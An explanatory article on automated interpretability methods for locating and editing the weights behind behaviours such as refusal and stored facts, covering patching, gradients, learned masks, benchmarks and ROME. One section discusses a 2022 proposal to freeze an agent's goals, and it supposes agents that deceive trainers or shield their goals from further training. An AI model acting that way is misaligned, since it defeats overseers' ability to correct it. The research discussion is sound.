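# Automated search for the weights behind a neural network's behaviour, and what freezing or editing them achieves

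## What it means to find the weights behind a behaviour

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a sentence, into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights, also called parameters. A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, has billions or even trillions of weights, and nobody chooses their values by hand. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025) describes the usual procedure. Developers start with random values and have the network predict the next word in a huge body of text. After each attempt, a separate algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct word slightly more likely.

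No step of this training labels a weight with what it does. The finished model may decline to explain how to build a bomb and may complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", but its file of weights has no entry for either behaviour. Anyone with the file can read every number in it, but there are too many to inspect by hand. *City-Sized Minds* (2026) estimates that a printout of a 200-billion-parameter model would cover about 46 square miles. Researchers have therefore built automated tests and searches that look for the weights behind a chosen behaviour. If these work well enough, an engineer could freeze or edit those weights without first working out how they produce the behaviour.

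### Weights, activations and the parts of a transformer

Weights stay the same from one input to the next. Activations are the values the network computes while it processes a particular input. A neuron is a unit that multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a simple function to produce its activation.

Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from one word position to another, and a block of neurons called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which works on each position separately. Heads and MLPs communicate through the residual stream, a list of numbers that every layer reads from and adds to. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write the stream after any layer as the sum of the encoded input and everything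 that the heads and MLPs have added so far. This makes it natural to ask what the output would be if one contribution were missing. Below, a component is any unit that a search can select, from a single weight to a whole layer.

Knowledge is distributed when many weights each carry a small part of it. One proposed explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so they must share neurons and weights.

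Any search for weights to freeze or edit needs to distinguish a component's weights from its activations. An attention head may be very active during a task only because it passes along something that earlier layers computed. *Weight Patching* (2026) points out that a component's importance in the activations does not establish that its own weights implement the ability.

### A behaviour is a set of inputs and a score

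"Refusing harmful requests" is too vague for an automated search. A tester has to define the behaviour for the search with a set of inputs, such as a hundred harmful requests, and a score, such as the number the model refuses. If the inputs include no harmless requests, a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score, so the score doesn't favour components that distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

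Even a careful search can produce an impressive list of components without showing that they carry the behaviour in question. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) examined Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, on prompts with a cue that sways its answer. The experiment scored 476 components by how much each contributed to the cue's effect. The top 24 recovered 91% of the effect, 2.85 times as much as random components of the same kinds from the same layers. That looks like a real pathway from cue to answer. A similar search on the model's *explanation* of its answer, scored by the shift in next-word probabilities at one position, also found 24 components that beat random ones, by a factor of 2.42. But this second score responds to any component that matters for producing text in general, so the search would yield a short, impressive list whether or not those components carried the cue. The result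 failed the check designed to distinguish the two cases.

### Ablation, patching, freezing and editing

Ablation means switching a component off, wholly or partly, for instance by setting its activation to zero or to its average value. If the score drops, the component contributed to the behaviour.

Patching replaces a component's activation or weights with those from another run or another model. Zhang and Nanda (2023) describe the common version, which takes three runs, in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. In the first, "clean" run, the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the experimenter saves its activations. In the second, "corrupted" run, it processes "The Colosseum is in". The third run repeats the Colosseum prompt with one component's activation restored from the clean run. If the answer moves to "Paris", that component carries information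 that matters to the answer. Restoring a clean value in this way tests whether the component is enough to bring back the original answer. The reverse, putting a corrupted value into a clean run, tests whether the model needs the component (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*).

The details of the set-up affect the answer here too. Zhang and Nanda found a clear peak around layer 16 of GPT-2 XL when they corrupted the prompt with random noise, but the peak did not stand out when they swapped in another landmark's name. They also found that scoring by the probability of the right answer can miss components that work against that answer.

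An engineer can freeze or edit the weights that a search finds. Freezing keeps those weights fixed while the rest of the model trains further, for example during fine-tuning, which is additional training on a narrower set of data. Editing gives them new values in order to change a behaviour. Ablation and patching test the current model, whereas freezing relies on a prediction about how the model will behave after further training.

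### Four claims that are easy to confuse

"These weights encode the behaviour" can mean at least four things: necessity, sufficiency, specificity or persistence. Barez and colleagues give formulas for the first three, and persistence is the additional claim that freezing relies on. In this section, S denotes the selected components.

- Necessity: switching S off stops the behaviour. The measure is 1 minus the score without S divided by the intact model's score, so a value of 1 means that the behaviour has gone.
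- Sufficiency: S produces the behaviour alone. The tester replaces the activations of everything outside S with reference values and divides the resulting score by the intact model's score.
- Specificity: switching S off harms little else. The measure is the size of the effect on the target behaviour, divided by the summed sizes of the effects on the target and on a list of control behaviours.
- Persistence: holding S fixed keeps the behaviour while everything else trains further. A natural measure is the score after that training divided by the score before it, compared with the same ratio for a run in which nothing was frozen.

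An imaginary network of ten neurons shows how much these can differ. It answers or refuses each request, depending on which gets the stronger push. Neuron 1 detects harmful requests and activates neuron 2, which pushes one unit towards refusal. Neuron 3 independently detects the same requests and activates neuron 4, which also pushes one unit towards refusal. Neuron 4 does this with its positive values, and its negative values carry the one in additions. Neurons 5 and 6 do the rest of the addition. Neurons 7 and 8 answer geography questions, and neurons 9 and 10 do nothing so far. The tester has a hundred harmful requests and a hundred additions that all need a carry, and the intact network gets every one of them right.

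| Neurons selected | Harmful requests refused with these off | Harmful requests refused with only these on | Additions right with these off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 and 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Neurons 1 and 2 are sufficient for refusal but not necessary, because 3 and 4 can still produce refusals without them. Neurons 2 and 4 are necessary but not sufficient, because they can't detect harm on their own. Switching them off also breaks addition, so their specificity is 100 divided by 200, or 0.5. Neurons 1 and 3 are necessary and have a specificity of 1, but they can't produce a refusal on their own. Neurons 1 and 3 are therefore the better choice for removing refusal without breaking addition, while 1 and 2 are better for making the smallest working copy of it.

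Neurons 1 to 4, which are jointly necessary and sufficient for refusal, are the obvious candidates for freezing. Suppose an engineer freezes every weight leading into and out of them, then trains the rest of the network to answer chemistry questions. Neuron 9 learns to push three units towards answering whenever a request mentions a chemical, while the two refusal pairs together push only two units towards refusing. If 95 of the hundred harmful requests mention a chemical, refusals fall from 100 to 5, even though the frozen weights are unchanged. Training on more geography instead might have left all hundred refusals in place with nothing frozen, so a test of freezing needs an unfrozen run for comparison.

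Quanta Magazine reports cases of "emergent self-repair", in which researchers deactivated part of a model and other components took over its function. When this happens, an ablation test, which deactivates a part to measure its importance, makes that part look less important than it was. Bayat Makou and colleagues ran an automated search repeatedly on five small models that had to copy a word from earlier in a sequence. They found 75 circuits, which are subsets of components and connections that are enough to reproduce a behaviour. The circuits differed in structure, partly depending on how common the words in the test inputs were, but further tests found no reliable evidence that they computed anything different. A search of this kind probably returns one of several adequate sets of components, so it would be a mistake to treat that set as the only location of the behaviour.

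Barez and colleagues say that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and that it typically explains 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour. They add that the components that carry out an algorithm can change during training while the ability remains. A location confirmed at one checkpoint (a saved copy of the model from one moment in training) may therefore be out of date at the next.

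### Freezing an agent's goals: a proposal from 2022

One motive for this work comes from AI safety. In *Selection Theorems*, CallumMcDougall (2022) collected the posts from a project on modularity with two co-authors, Avery and Lucius Bushnaq. The project began at that year's AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme, where the researcher John Wentworth mentored the team. A system is modular when its parts interact more within themselves than with one another, as organs in a body do. The team wanted to know when learning produces modular networks.

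To illustrate where such knowledge might lead, they sketched a way to train a superintelligent agent. Developers would start with an agent too weak to do serious harm or trick its trainers, and use trial and error to give it good goals. They would then locate those goals inside the network and freeze the corresponding parameters. They would keep training the remaining parameters until the agent was far more capable than people but still pursued its original goals.

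For the plan to work, the early agent's goals must be good, and its developers must be able to tell. The goals must sit in a limited set of weights, separate enough from the agent's knowledge and skills that these can keep growing after the goals are frozen. Later training must also favour continued use of the frozen weights over the growth of new goals elsewhere, which is the neuron 9 problem on a much larger scale. The team recognised this last difficulty but left it to a future quantitative theory of what training selects for, which they did not have. They said they highly doubted the plan would work as it stood. Their early experiments on modularity were not encouraging either. They tried to reproduce a 2005 result in which tiny simulated networks evolved clean modules when their task kept alternating between two related goals, but they got tangled networks under every setting they tried.

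A commenter raised a different objection, that freezing might be unnecessary. The commenter had in mind a view on which an agent settles into a fixed character before it reaches superintelligence, either sharing its developers' values, accepting correction, or deceiving. The commenter asked why further training would spoil the early agent's values if they already carry over correctly to new situations.

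The respondent partly agreed. An agent that understood its training environment, its own parameters and the dynamics of gradient descent (the method used to adjust its weights) could probably protect its goals during training. But the plan assumes an agent too weak to trick its trainers, and an agent that weak probably could not tell them how to preserve its values either. The respondent did not want to base a security strategy on the coincidence of an agent that could give this advice but could not trick its trainers. This objection seems right. It is a reason not to count on the agent's help, but it leaves open whether freezing weights would work any better.

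### What a person still has to decide

Researchers can search for weights without understanding much about how they work. They can switch off neurons 1 and 3 and count refusals without knowing why those neurons detect harm. It is also safer not to claim to know why. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) warns that a component can matter to a behaviour, carry readable information about it and pass an ablation test, and still not merit the role a researcher wants to assign it.

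In the survey's division of labour, people choose the inputs, the score and the acceptable side effects, and automation applies these criteria. The choices affect whether a target looks specific, because a search cannot detect damage to an ability that nobody measured. If the tester of the ten-neuron network had left additions off the list of control behaviours, neurons 2 and 4 would have looked like a perfectly specific target.

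The choice of inputs also limits what a successful test can show. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use refusal as an example. If changing the activations at some layer changes how often a model refuses, this shows that intervening there affects refusal under the conditions tested. It does not show that the layer is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold against new jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. Researchers often leave such limits unstated. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, audited ten interpretability papers and found none with a dedicated section on the assumptions behind its causal claims. An audit of thirty papers with two human coders had similar results, although some exact counts depended on the coding rules.

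Choosing the inputs and the score may be the hardest part of the 2022 proposal. A tester can write down a hundred harmful requests, but to locate an agent's goals, the tester would need inputs that distinguish an agent with good goals from one that has merely behaved well so far. Many of the situations that would distinguish them may arise only once the agent is much more capable than the one being tested.

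## Automated search on benchmark tasks: finding the parts a model needs

Quiz questions are much easier to turn into a set of inputs and a score than an agent's goals, because each question has one right answer and a program can measure how strongly a model prefers it. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) uses such questions in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a shared test for methods that look for the parts of a network needed for a task. Before then, researchers had often chosen their own scores to judge each new method, which made it hard to tell whether the methods were improving.

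### The tasks and the score

The benchmark has four tasks:

- Indirect objects: 40,000 sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which the model should finish with "Mary".
- Arithmetic: about 75,000 additions and subtractions of numbers with one or two digits.
- Multiple choice: 260 questions that contain their own answers. The prompt might state that a box is brown, ask for its colour and list four colours.
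- School science: 7,500 multiple-choice questions from an older test called ARC, in an easy and a hard set.

The four models range from GPT-2 Small, with 117 million weights, to Llama-3.1-8B, with 8 billion, which is still small by current standards. Mueller and colleagues looked for the parts behind an ability only in models that had it, which left twelve pairs of model and task, counting addition and subtraction separately. Llama got 96% of the additions and 79% of the hard science questions right, whereas GPT-2 Small got 92% of the indirect objects right and almost nothing else.

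Each question has a fixed partner, such as the same multiple-choice question with its options in another order. To switch a component off, the tester patches in its activation from the partner question. The choice of partner partly defines the task. If the partner of the Mary sentence has a random name in place of "Mary", the search looks for parts that make "Mary" more likely than a random name, which are not quite the same as the parts that produce "Mary".

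The benchmark scores a circuit with a sufficiency test, patching everything outside it. Let m be the gap between the model's raw scores (logits) for the right answer to the original question and the right answer to its partner. The faithfulness of the circuit is then

faithfulness = [m(circuit) − m(nothing)] / [m(whole model) − m(nothing)]

where m(nothing) is the gap with every component patched. Suppose the gap is 4 for the whole model, −4 with everything patched, and 2 for the circuit. The faithfulness is (2 + 4) / (4 + 4), or 0.75. A value of 1 means that the circuit prefers the right answer exactly as strongly as the whole model does.

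A larger circuit can reach a faithfulness of 1 more easily, so the benchmark uses circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. Two scores summarise the curve of faithfulness against size. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line at 1, and 0 is best. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), on a competition that used the benchmark, recommends CPR for finding the parts that make a model do well, and CMD for explaining everything the model does on a task, including unwanted behaviour. CMD is probably the more relevant score for freezing a behaviour as it stands.

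### One intervention per component

The most direct search patches one component, records how much m changes, and restores the component before moving on to the next. It then ranks the components by how much each one changed m. This takes one run of the model (a forward pass) for each component on each pair of questions.

Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, each with 32 attention heads and 14,336 MLP neurons. At an illustrative speed of 100 runs a second, a single pair of questions would take this long:

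| What the search switches off | Runs needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Each attention head | 1,024 | 10 seconds |
| Each MLP neuron | 458,752 | 76 minutes |
| Each pair of MLP neurons | about 105 billion | 33 years |
| Each subset of the attention heads | 2^1024, or about 10^308 | beyond any computer |

Testing neurons one at a time is slow but possible, but it misses components that back each other up. Suppose a network's output is a + b, capped at 1, where a and b are how far components A and B are on, from 0 to 1. With both fully on, the output is 1. It stays at 1 if either one is turned off, and falls to 0 only if both are. A search that patches one component at a time therefore gives A and B the same score as a component that does nothing. Testing every pair would reveal them but would take 33 years, as the table shows, and a behaviour with two backups would require testing triples.

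ACDC, an algorithm that Conmy and colleagues published in 2023, partly solves this problem. It also tests the network piece by piece, but if removing a piece barely changes the behaviour, that piece stays out for the rest of the search. In the example, ACDC would remove A without changing the output, then keep B because removing it too would make the output collapse. It would therefore return B, or A if it had started with B. Either result is a working circuit, but it doesn't show that the other exists.

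On the benchmark, exact patching often failed to beat approximations of it. Mueller and colleagues patched connections one at a time in the two smallest models. On the indirect-object task, this gave an excellent CMD of 0.02 for GPT-2 Small but 0.49 for Qwen-2.5 0.5B, where random circuits got 0.72. In a model they built with a known circuit, exact patching ranked a true connection above a false one only 28% of the time, which is worse than guessing. They suggest two causes. The method is so slow that they used fewer examples, and scoring each connection alone may not predict what happens when many are off together. The second cause can't fully explain the results, because a faster approximation that also scores each connection alone got 0.15 on the same Qwen task and 73% on the known circuit.

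### Gradients

That approximation uses the gradient, which measures how fast m changes when an activation changes slightly. One backward pass, a calculation that runs from the output back to the input, gives the gradient for every component at once. Input-times-gradient multiplies this slope by the distance between the component's two activations:

score = [h(original) − h(partner)] × (slope of m with respect to h, at the original question)

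Here h is the component's activation. The method assumes that the slope is constant between the two activations, which isn't true in the example. With A and B both fully on, a + b is 2, well above the maximum that counts, so a small change in either makes no difference. Both slopes are 0, and input-times-gradient misses A and B just as single patching does.

Integrated gradients replaces the single slope with an average over several points between the partner and the original:

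score = [h(original) − h(partner)] × (1/n) × (sum of the slopes at n evenly spaced points)

If A and B go gradually from off to on together, the output rises for the first half of the path and stays flat for the second. The slope is 1 and then 0, so A and B each get a score of 0.5. A component that does nothing gets 0, so the method can pick out A and B as the redundant pair without testing components two at a time.

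Mueller and colleagues compared the methods and found that a version of integrated gradients, applied to connections with five points per path, did best on average. On Llama, its CMD was 0.01 on the indirect-object task and 0.00 on arithmetic, compared with roughly 0.75 for random circuits. It rose to 0.11 on the easy science questions and 0.22 on the hard ones. Searches that could select only whole heads and MLP blocks did much worse, with CMDs of 0.67 on both science sets. Selecting a whole block includes all of its outgoing connections, whether or not the task needs them.

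### Learned masks

Mask learning turns the search into a training problem. Each component gets a mask value between 0 and 1. At 1, the component keeps its own activation, at 0 it takes the partner's, and in between it gets a blend. Gradient descent adjusts the mask values while the model's weights stay fixed. One term in the objective keeps the behaviour intact, and a second pushes as many mask values as possible towards 0. Because many components are partly patched at once, the search can detect effects that patching one component at a time misses.

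Edge pruning, which Bhaskar and colleagues introduced in 2024, applies this to connections. It adds random noise that pushes each mask value towards 0 or 1, and steers the search towards leaving out a target share of the connections. Such methods are sensitive to their settings, and each new target requires a new training run. Mueller and colleagues tested one mask method, uniform gradient sampling. It matched the best gradient methods on the indirect-object task in the two smallest models, but needed too much memory for the larger ones.

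### Matryoshka Attribution

In September 2026, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, removed the need for a separate run at each size. Their method learns one score per component, and the scores put all the components in order. It works as follows:

1. Give every component a score of 0.
2. Draw a random budget k, anywhere from 1 to one less than the number of components.
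3. Turn the scores into mask values with a sigmoid, a smooth function whose output lies between 0 and 1. Add the same constant to every score first, chosen so that the mask values sum to k.
4. Run the model on a question, blending each component's activation with its partner value according to the mask.
5. Adjust the scores by gradient descent so that the original answer comes back more strongly. Return to step 2 with a new budget and a new question.

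The sigmoid in step 3 is a soft version of "keep the top k". A larger budget raises every mask value without changing their order, so the top ten components at one budget are always among the top twenty at a larger one. No penalty term is necessary because the budget already limits how much of the model stays on.

The random budget helps because small budgets turn A and B down so far that neither can fully make up for the loss of the other. Suppose the example also has three idle components. When k is 1, all five mask values start at 0.2, so a + b is 0.4 and turning up either A or B would improve the output. Their slopes are 1, the idle components' slopes are 0, and the average is 0.4. The update compares each slope with the average, so A and B rise in the ranking and the idle three fall. The same happens when k is 2. When k is 3 or 4, a + b is already above 1, and nothing changes.

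Arora and colleagues proved that, under plain gradient descent and averaged over budgets, the first step of their method gives the integrated-gradients scores minus their mean, with extra weight on the middle of the path. Later steps differ because the mask is no longer the same for every component, and the gains seem to come from these steps. In a search over whole heads and MLP blocks, the average CPR on the benchmark's validation questions was 1.33 with the learning switched off, about the same as integrated gradients. It rose to 2.06 after 500 steps and 2.30 after 5,000.

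On the benchmark's official leaderboard, which uses a secret test set, the version for connections scored an average CPR of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. It led on every pair of model and task, by 46% to 343%.

The results for compute are more mixed. For whole heads and MLP blocks, Matryoshka Attribution took 500 backward passes per task. Patching one component at a time took between 63,000 and 144,000 forward passes, and integrated gradients with 30 points took 3,000 to 30,000 backward passes. Older mask methods took 3,000 backward passes for one setting, and about fifty times as much compute as Matryoshka Attribution to cover a range of sizes. For connections, however, Matryoshka Attribution needed 5,000 backward passes, as many as edge pruning and at least as many as integrated gradients with five points.

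A CPR of 5.6 is also strange for a score built from faithfulness, because a circuit that matched the model at every size would score about 1. A score of 5.6 means that the circuits prefer the right answer, on average, more than five times as strongly as the model does. They can do this by leaving out the parts of the model that work against the right answer. Such circuits are useful to someone who wants the helpful parts, but they don't reproduce the model's behaviour.

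Arora and colleagues point out this flaw and a second one. Because CPR measures area on a linear scale, circuits below 1% of the model contribute less than a hundredth of it, while those from 50% to 100% contribute half. A random ranking scores about 0.25 only because the last "circuit" is the whole model. The team therefore added a measure called compactness, which is the share of questions on which the circuit still ranks the right answer higher, averaged with much more weight on small circuits.

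Matryoshka Attribution's lead mostly disappears on compactness. For whole heads and MLP blocks, it averaged 0.47 on the test questions, and integrated gradients with ten points averaged 0.47 on the validation questions. For other kinds of component, Matryoshka Attribution was either ahead or close behind. It could beat integrated gradients if small budgets came up more often in training, but its CPR would be somewhat worse. The method is clearly the best available at finding parts that help a model on a task, but its advantage at finding the smallest working set is much less certain.

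### From one task to another

Arora and colleagues tested whether a ranking applies beyond the questions used to produce it by taking the ranking from one task and trying it on others in Llama. The same two attention heads, one in layer 15 and one in layer 16, ranked high for subtraction, addition and a task about months. Earlier work on arithmetic had also identified these heads. Rankings transferred better between tasks whose scores agreed more closely. Arora and colleagues highlight task pairs with strong transfer, so these examples don't show how well a typical ranking transfers.

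This result suggests that the search found parts with a general role in arithmetic, not quirks of one set of prompts. But editing those two heads to alter subtraction would probably disturb addition and the months task too.

Matryoshka Attribution and the weaker gradient methods ranked attention heads in much the same order, but they ranked MLP blocks quite differently. All of these searches start from predefined heads, blocks or neurons, whereas parameter decomposition, covered in a later section, also learns the parts. These searches rank activations rather than weights, although Arora and colleagues have a version for weights, which the section on instruction following covers.

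Finding out what the selected parts compute seems harder to automate. In the benchmark's second track, the search must find where a model stores a particular quantity, such as the carried one in 17 + 25. If it has found the right place, copying in the "no carry" state from 30 + 47 should change the model's answer from 42 to 32. The best method overall, distributed alignment search, needs a person to first propose the algorithm the model might be using. Even then, in the best layer of Llama, the model's answers matched the algorithm's predictions only 65% of the time. Sparse autoencoders, a popular tool that breaks activations into features without such guidance, did no better than raw neurons.

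### Can a score mislead?

Theorists have proved several discouraging results about searches like these. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a theorem about methods that score each feature of an input, such as a patient's age or a pixel, and are both complete and linear. A method is complete if the scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the input and its average output on some baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature gets the score it would get on its own. Integrated gradients has both properties.

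A second imaginary network outputs (a + b) / 2, so A and B each contribute half. Integrated gradients gives each of them 0.5, as it did in the first network, where either one alone could produce the full output. The scores alone therefore can't distinguish the two networks, even though a small reduction in A lowers the output of the second and has no effect on the first.

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this happens very generally. Suppose a tester wants to know how the output responds to one feature near a particular input, and decides from the scores alone. Let sensitivity be how reliably the tester detects an effect that exists, and specificity how reliably the tester rules out one that doesn't, both in the worst case over all models that the network could be. Then

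specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

which is no better than flipping a coin. The theorem needs only that the class of models be rich enough to include simple functions made of straight pieces, and ordinary neural networks are. In experiments on eight standard datasets, integrated gradients did about as badly as the theorem would suggest.

The theorem concerns input features and small changes, whereas a circuit search switches off most of a network. More importantly, it concerns a tester who looks only at the scores. On the benchmark, the tester uses the scores to choose a circuit, then runs the circuit and measures what happens. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend a similar approach, in which the tester defines the task precisely and queries the model directly. Integrated gradients did well under these conditions. The theorem is therefore a good reason to test every circuit chosen using gradients,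 but only a weak reason to reject gradients as a way of choosing them.

Arora and colleagues reply that the theorem does not cover their method. Adding 10 to every Matryoshka score leaves the ranking unchanged, so the scores can't be complete, and they aren't linear either. Arora and colleagues put more weight on a second argument, that their method directly optimises the outcome the user cares about, as Bilodeau and colleagues had urged. The second argument is better, because a method can fall outside an impossibility theorem and still be unreliable. The case for this method rests on its test results.

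Giving each part its own score has a related limit. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that one score per feature can fail even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, while scores for whole groups can succeed. For example, separate scores for A and B cannot express that either one is enough.

### How hard is the search itself?

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) showed in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* that finding a circuit of limited size that reproduces a network's output is NP-hard, even for a single input. A fast method that always worked would also solve a large family of other difficult problems quickly, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. The problem remains hard when the network is shallow, or when the circuit may be larger than the smallest one by a fixed number of neurons. It is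 harder still when the circuit must work on every possible input.

Finding the components that break a behaviour when switched off, or transfer it when patched, is also NP-hard. But for a single input, or a fixed set of inputs in the case of patching, these problems can be translated into satisfiability, a standard logic problem for which good practical solvers exist.

Adolfi and colleagues also found an easier problem, which is to find a quasi-minimal circuit. Such a circuit reproduces the behaviour and contains at least one known neuron whose removal breaks it. One way to find one is to consider removing the network's neurons one at a time, in any order. The full network works and the empty one doesn't, so at some point a single removal must break it. By halving the range each time, a tester could find that point among 458,752 neurons in 19 runs. The neurons left just before that removal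 form the circuit, but it may still contain hundreds of thousands that do nothing.

This helps explain why practical searches have had mixed results. Adolfi and colleagues argue that ACDC runs so fast that it probably can't solve the hard problems, but that it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. Its output can therefore look impressive yet contain many unnecessary parts or fail on inputs outside the test set.

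The hardness results describe the worst case, and they cover multilayer perceptrons, so they bear more directly on searches among a transformer's MLP neurons than on searches among its attention heads. Trained networks might have a structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far suggests otherwise, although they wrote before Matryoshka Attribution. The results in Matryoshka Attribution don't contradict theirs, because nobody knows the smallest circuit for a benchmark task in Llama, or how close the search came to it. An engineer may not need the smallest circuit anyway, since freezing some idle neurons is fine if the model can still learn what it needs to with the rest of its weights.

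### More than one right answer

Redundancy causes a problem that more computing power wouldn't solve. In the first network, no sufficiency test can distinguish A from B, and the 75 copying circuits that Bayat Makou and colleagues found suggest that real models have such alternatives too.

Stricter tests don't necessarily show that a circuit contains only the parts a model needs. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* examines three tests proposed for the indirect-object task, which check whether a circuit is faithful, complete (leaves out nothing that matters) and minimal. It reports that a circuit can pass all three and still contain a smaller circuit that also passes them. Removing a component even makes some incomplete circuits complete.

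Repeated searches can still be fairly consistent. Arora and colleagues ran two older mask methods at many sizes, without forcing the smaller circuits to lie inside the larger ones. On average, 97% of a smaller circuit's components also appeared in the larger circuit with one method, and 90% with the other. But these figures compare each method with itself, so they would be high even if every search selected A and missed B for the same reason.

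Missing B matters most to an engineer who wants to remove the behaviour, because that requires disabling at least one component in every circuit that can produce it. Adolfi and colleagues proved that finding such a set of components is also NP-hard, but checking a short list for redundancy is feasible. Twenty suspect neurons have about a million subsets, so a tester who ran the model 100 times a second could try switching off each subset in about three hours. The check will expose the redundancy between A and B, but only if the search put both on the list.

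## Facts: does finding where one is stored show where to edit it?

Switching components off shows which of them a behaviour currently depends on. An engineer who then edits those components assumes that they are also the best place to change the behaviour. Researchers have tested this assumption most thoroughly on simple facts, such as which city the Space Needle is in. Facts are convenient for such tests because the prompt is short, the right answer is a word or two, and the edit has an obvious aim, which is to make the model give a different answer.

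### Tracing a fact to a layer

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing, the form of activation patching that corrupts the prompt with random noise. In "The Space Needle is in downtown", the experimenter adds noise to the vectors that stand for "Space Needle", which usually makes the model lose the answer "Seattle". The experimenter then restores one hidden state at a time, meaning the contents of the residual stream at one word position after one layer. Each hidden state gets a score:

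indirect effect = P(Seattle, with noise and this state restored) − P(Seattle, with noise)

Meng and colleagues averaged these scores over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state, at layer 15 and the last piece of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that position, the MLPs had a peak effect of 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Restoring a state in a low layer lost its effect when they held the later MLPs at their noisy values, but not when they held attention at its noisy values.

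They therefore proposed that the middle MLPs take in an encoding of the subject and output its properties, which attention in later layers copies to the end of the sentence. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store any fact equally well. However, Zhang and Nanda's comparison showed that the peak in the middle layers depends partly on using noise.

### Rewriting one matrix

Meng and colleagues then built an editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), to test their account. An MLP contains two matrices. The first produces the activations of its neurons, and the second, W, turns those activations into the vector that the MLP adds to the residual stream. ROME treats W as a lookup table in which the neurons' activations are a key, k, and the vector Wk is the value stored under it. To move the Space Needle to Paris, it takes three steps:

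1. Find the key k* for "Space Needle" by averaging the activations at the end of the name over a set of short random texts that lead up to it.
2. Find a value v* that makes the model answer "Paris". Gradient descent searches for this vector, with a penalty for changing how the model completes "Space Needle is a". No weights change yet.
3. Change W so that it returns v* for k*.

The formula for the third step is

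new W = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

The vector v* − Wk* is the gap between the value the editor wants and the one W returns now. The matrix C, which Meng and colleagues estimated from Wikipedia, describes which keys are common in ordinary text. The small T turns a column of numbers into a row. A column times a row gives a matrix of rank one, which is where the method gets its name. Of all the matrices that return v* for k*, the edited W changes the values of the other keys least, measured by total squared error.

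A lookup table with two-number keys and values shows what can go wrong. In each value, the first number favours "Seattle" and the second favours "Paris". Let W and C both be [1 0; 0 1], where the semicolon separates the rows, so W initially returns each key unchanged. The Space Needle's key is (1, 0), and the edit should change its value from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Then Λ = ((0, 1) − (1, 0)) / 1 = (−1, 1). The update is [−1 0; 1 0], and the new W is [0 0; 1 1].

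| Subject | Key | Value before the edit | Value after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space Needle | (1, 0) | (1, 0), Seattle | (0, 1), Paris |
| Eiffel Tower | (0, 1) | (0, 1), Paris | (0, 1), Paris |
| Pike Place Market | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.8, 0.6), Seattle | (0, 1.4), Paris |

The Eiffel Tower's key is at right angles to the Space Needle's, so the edit does not affect the Eiffel Tower. The key for Pike Place Market, another Seattle landmark, has an overlap of 0.8 with the Space Needle's, so it receives 0.8 of the change. The edit therefore unintentionally changes the market's stored location to Paris as well.

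A better C helps only a little here. If C is computed from the keys for the market and the Eiffel Tower, the formula spreads the error between them. The market's value becomes (0.21, 1.19) and the Eiffel Tower's becomes (0.35, 0.65). The total squared error falls from 1.28 to 0.94, but the edited matrix still places the market in Paris. No matrix could change the Space Needle's value without changing at least one of the others, because the market's key is a mixture of the Space Needle's and the Eiffel Tower's. Keys in a real model have thousands of entries, which leaves more room to edit one fact without changing others, but the model also stores far more than three facts.

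Fixing the accidental change with a second edit makes things worse. Suppose the engineer goes back to the simple C and gives the market the value (1, 0). W becomes [0.8 0.6; −0.12 0.16]. This puts the market back in Seattle, but it also puts the Space Needle there, with the value (0.8, −0.12), which undoes the first edit. The Eiffel Tower, with the value (0.6, 0.16), moves to Seattle too. Any method that edits facts one after another in the same matrix has to deal with this kind of interference.

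### Side effects in real models

To measure such accidents, Meng and colleagues compiled CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false facts to insert. It comes with rephrased prompts and with prompts about similar subjects whose answers should stay the same. On 7,500 of these facts in GPT-2 XL, the results were as follows, in percent:

| Method | Prefers the new answer | Prefers it when rephrased | Still prefers the true answer for similar subjects |
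|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

ROME lowered the score on similar subjects by only 2.7 points, while ordinary fine-tuning lowered it by almost 38. Edits worked best at the last token of the subject's name and in the middle layers, which seemed to confirm the tracing results.

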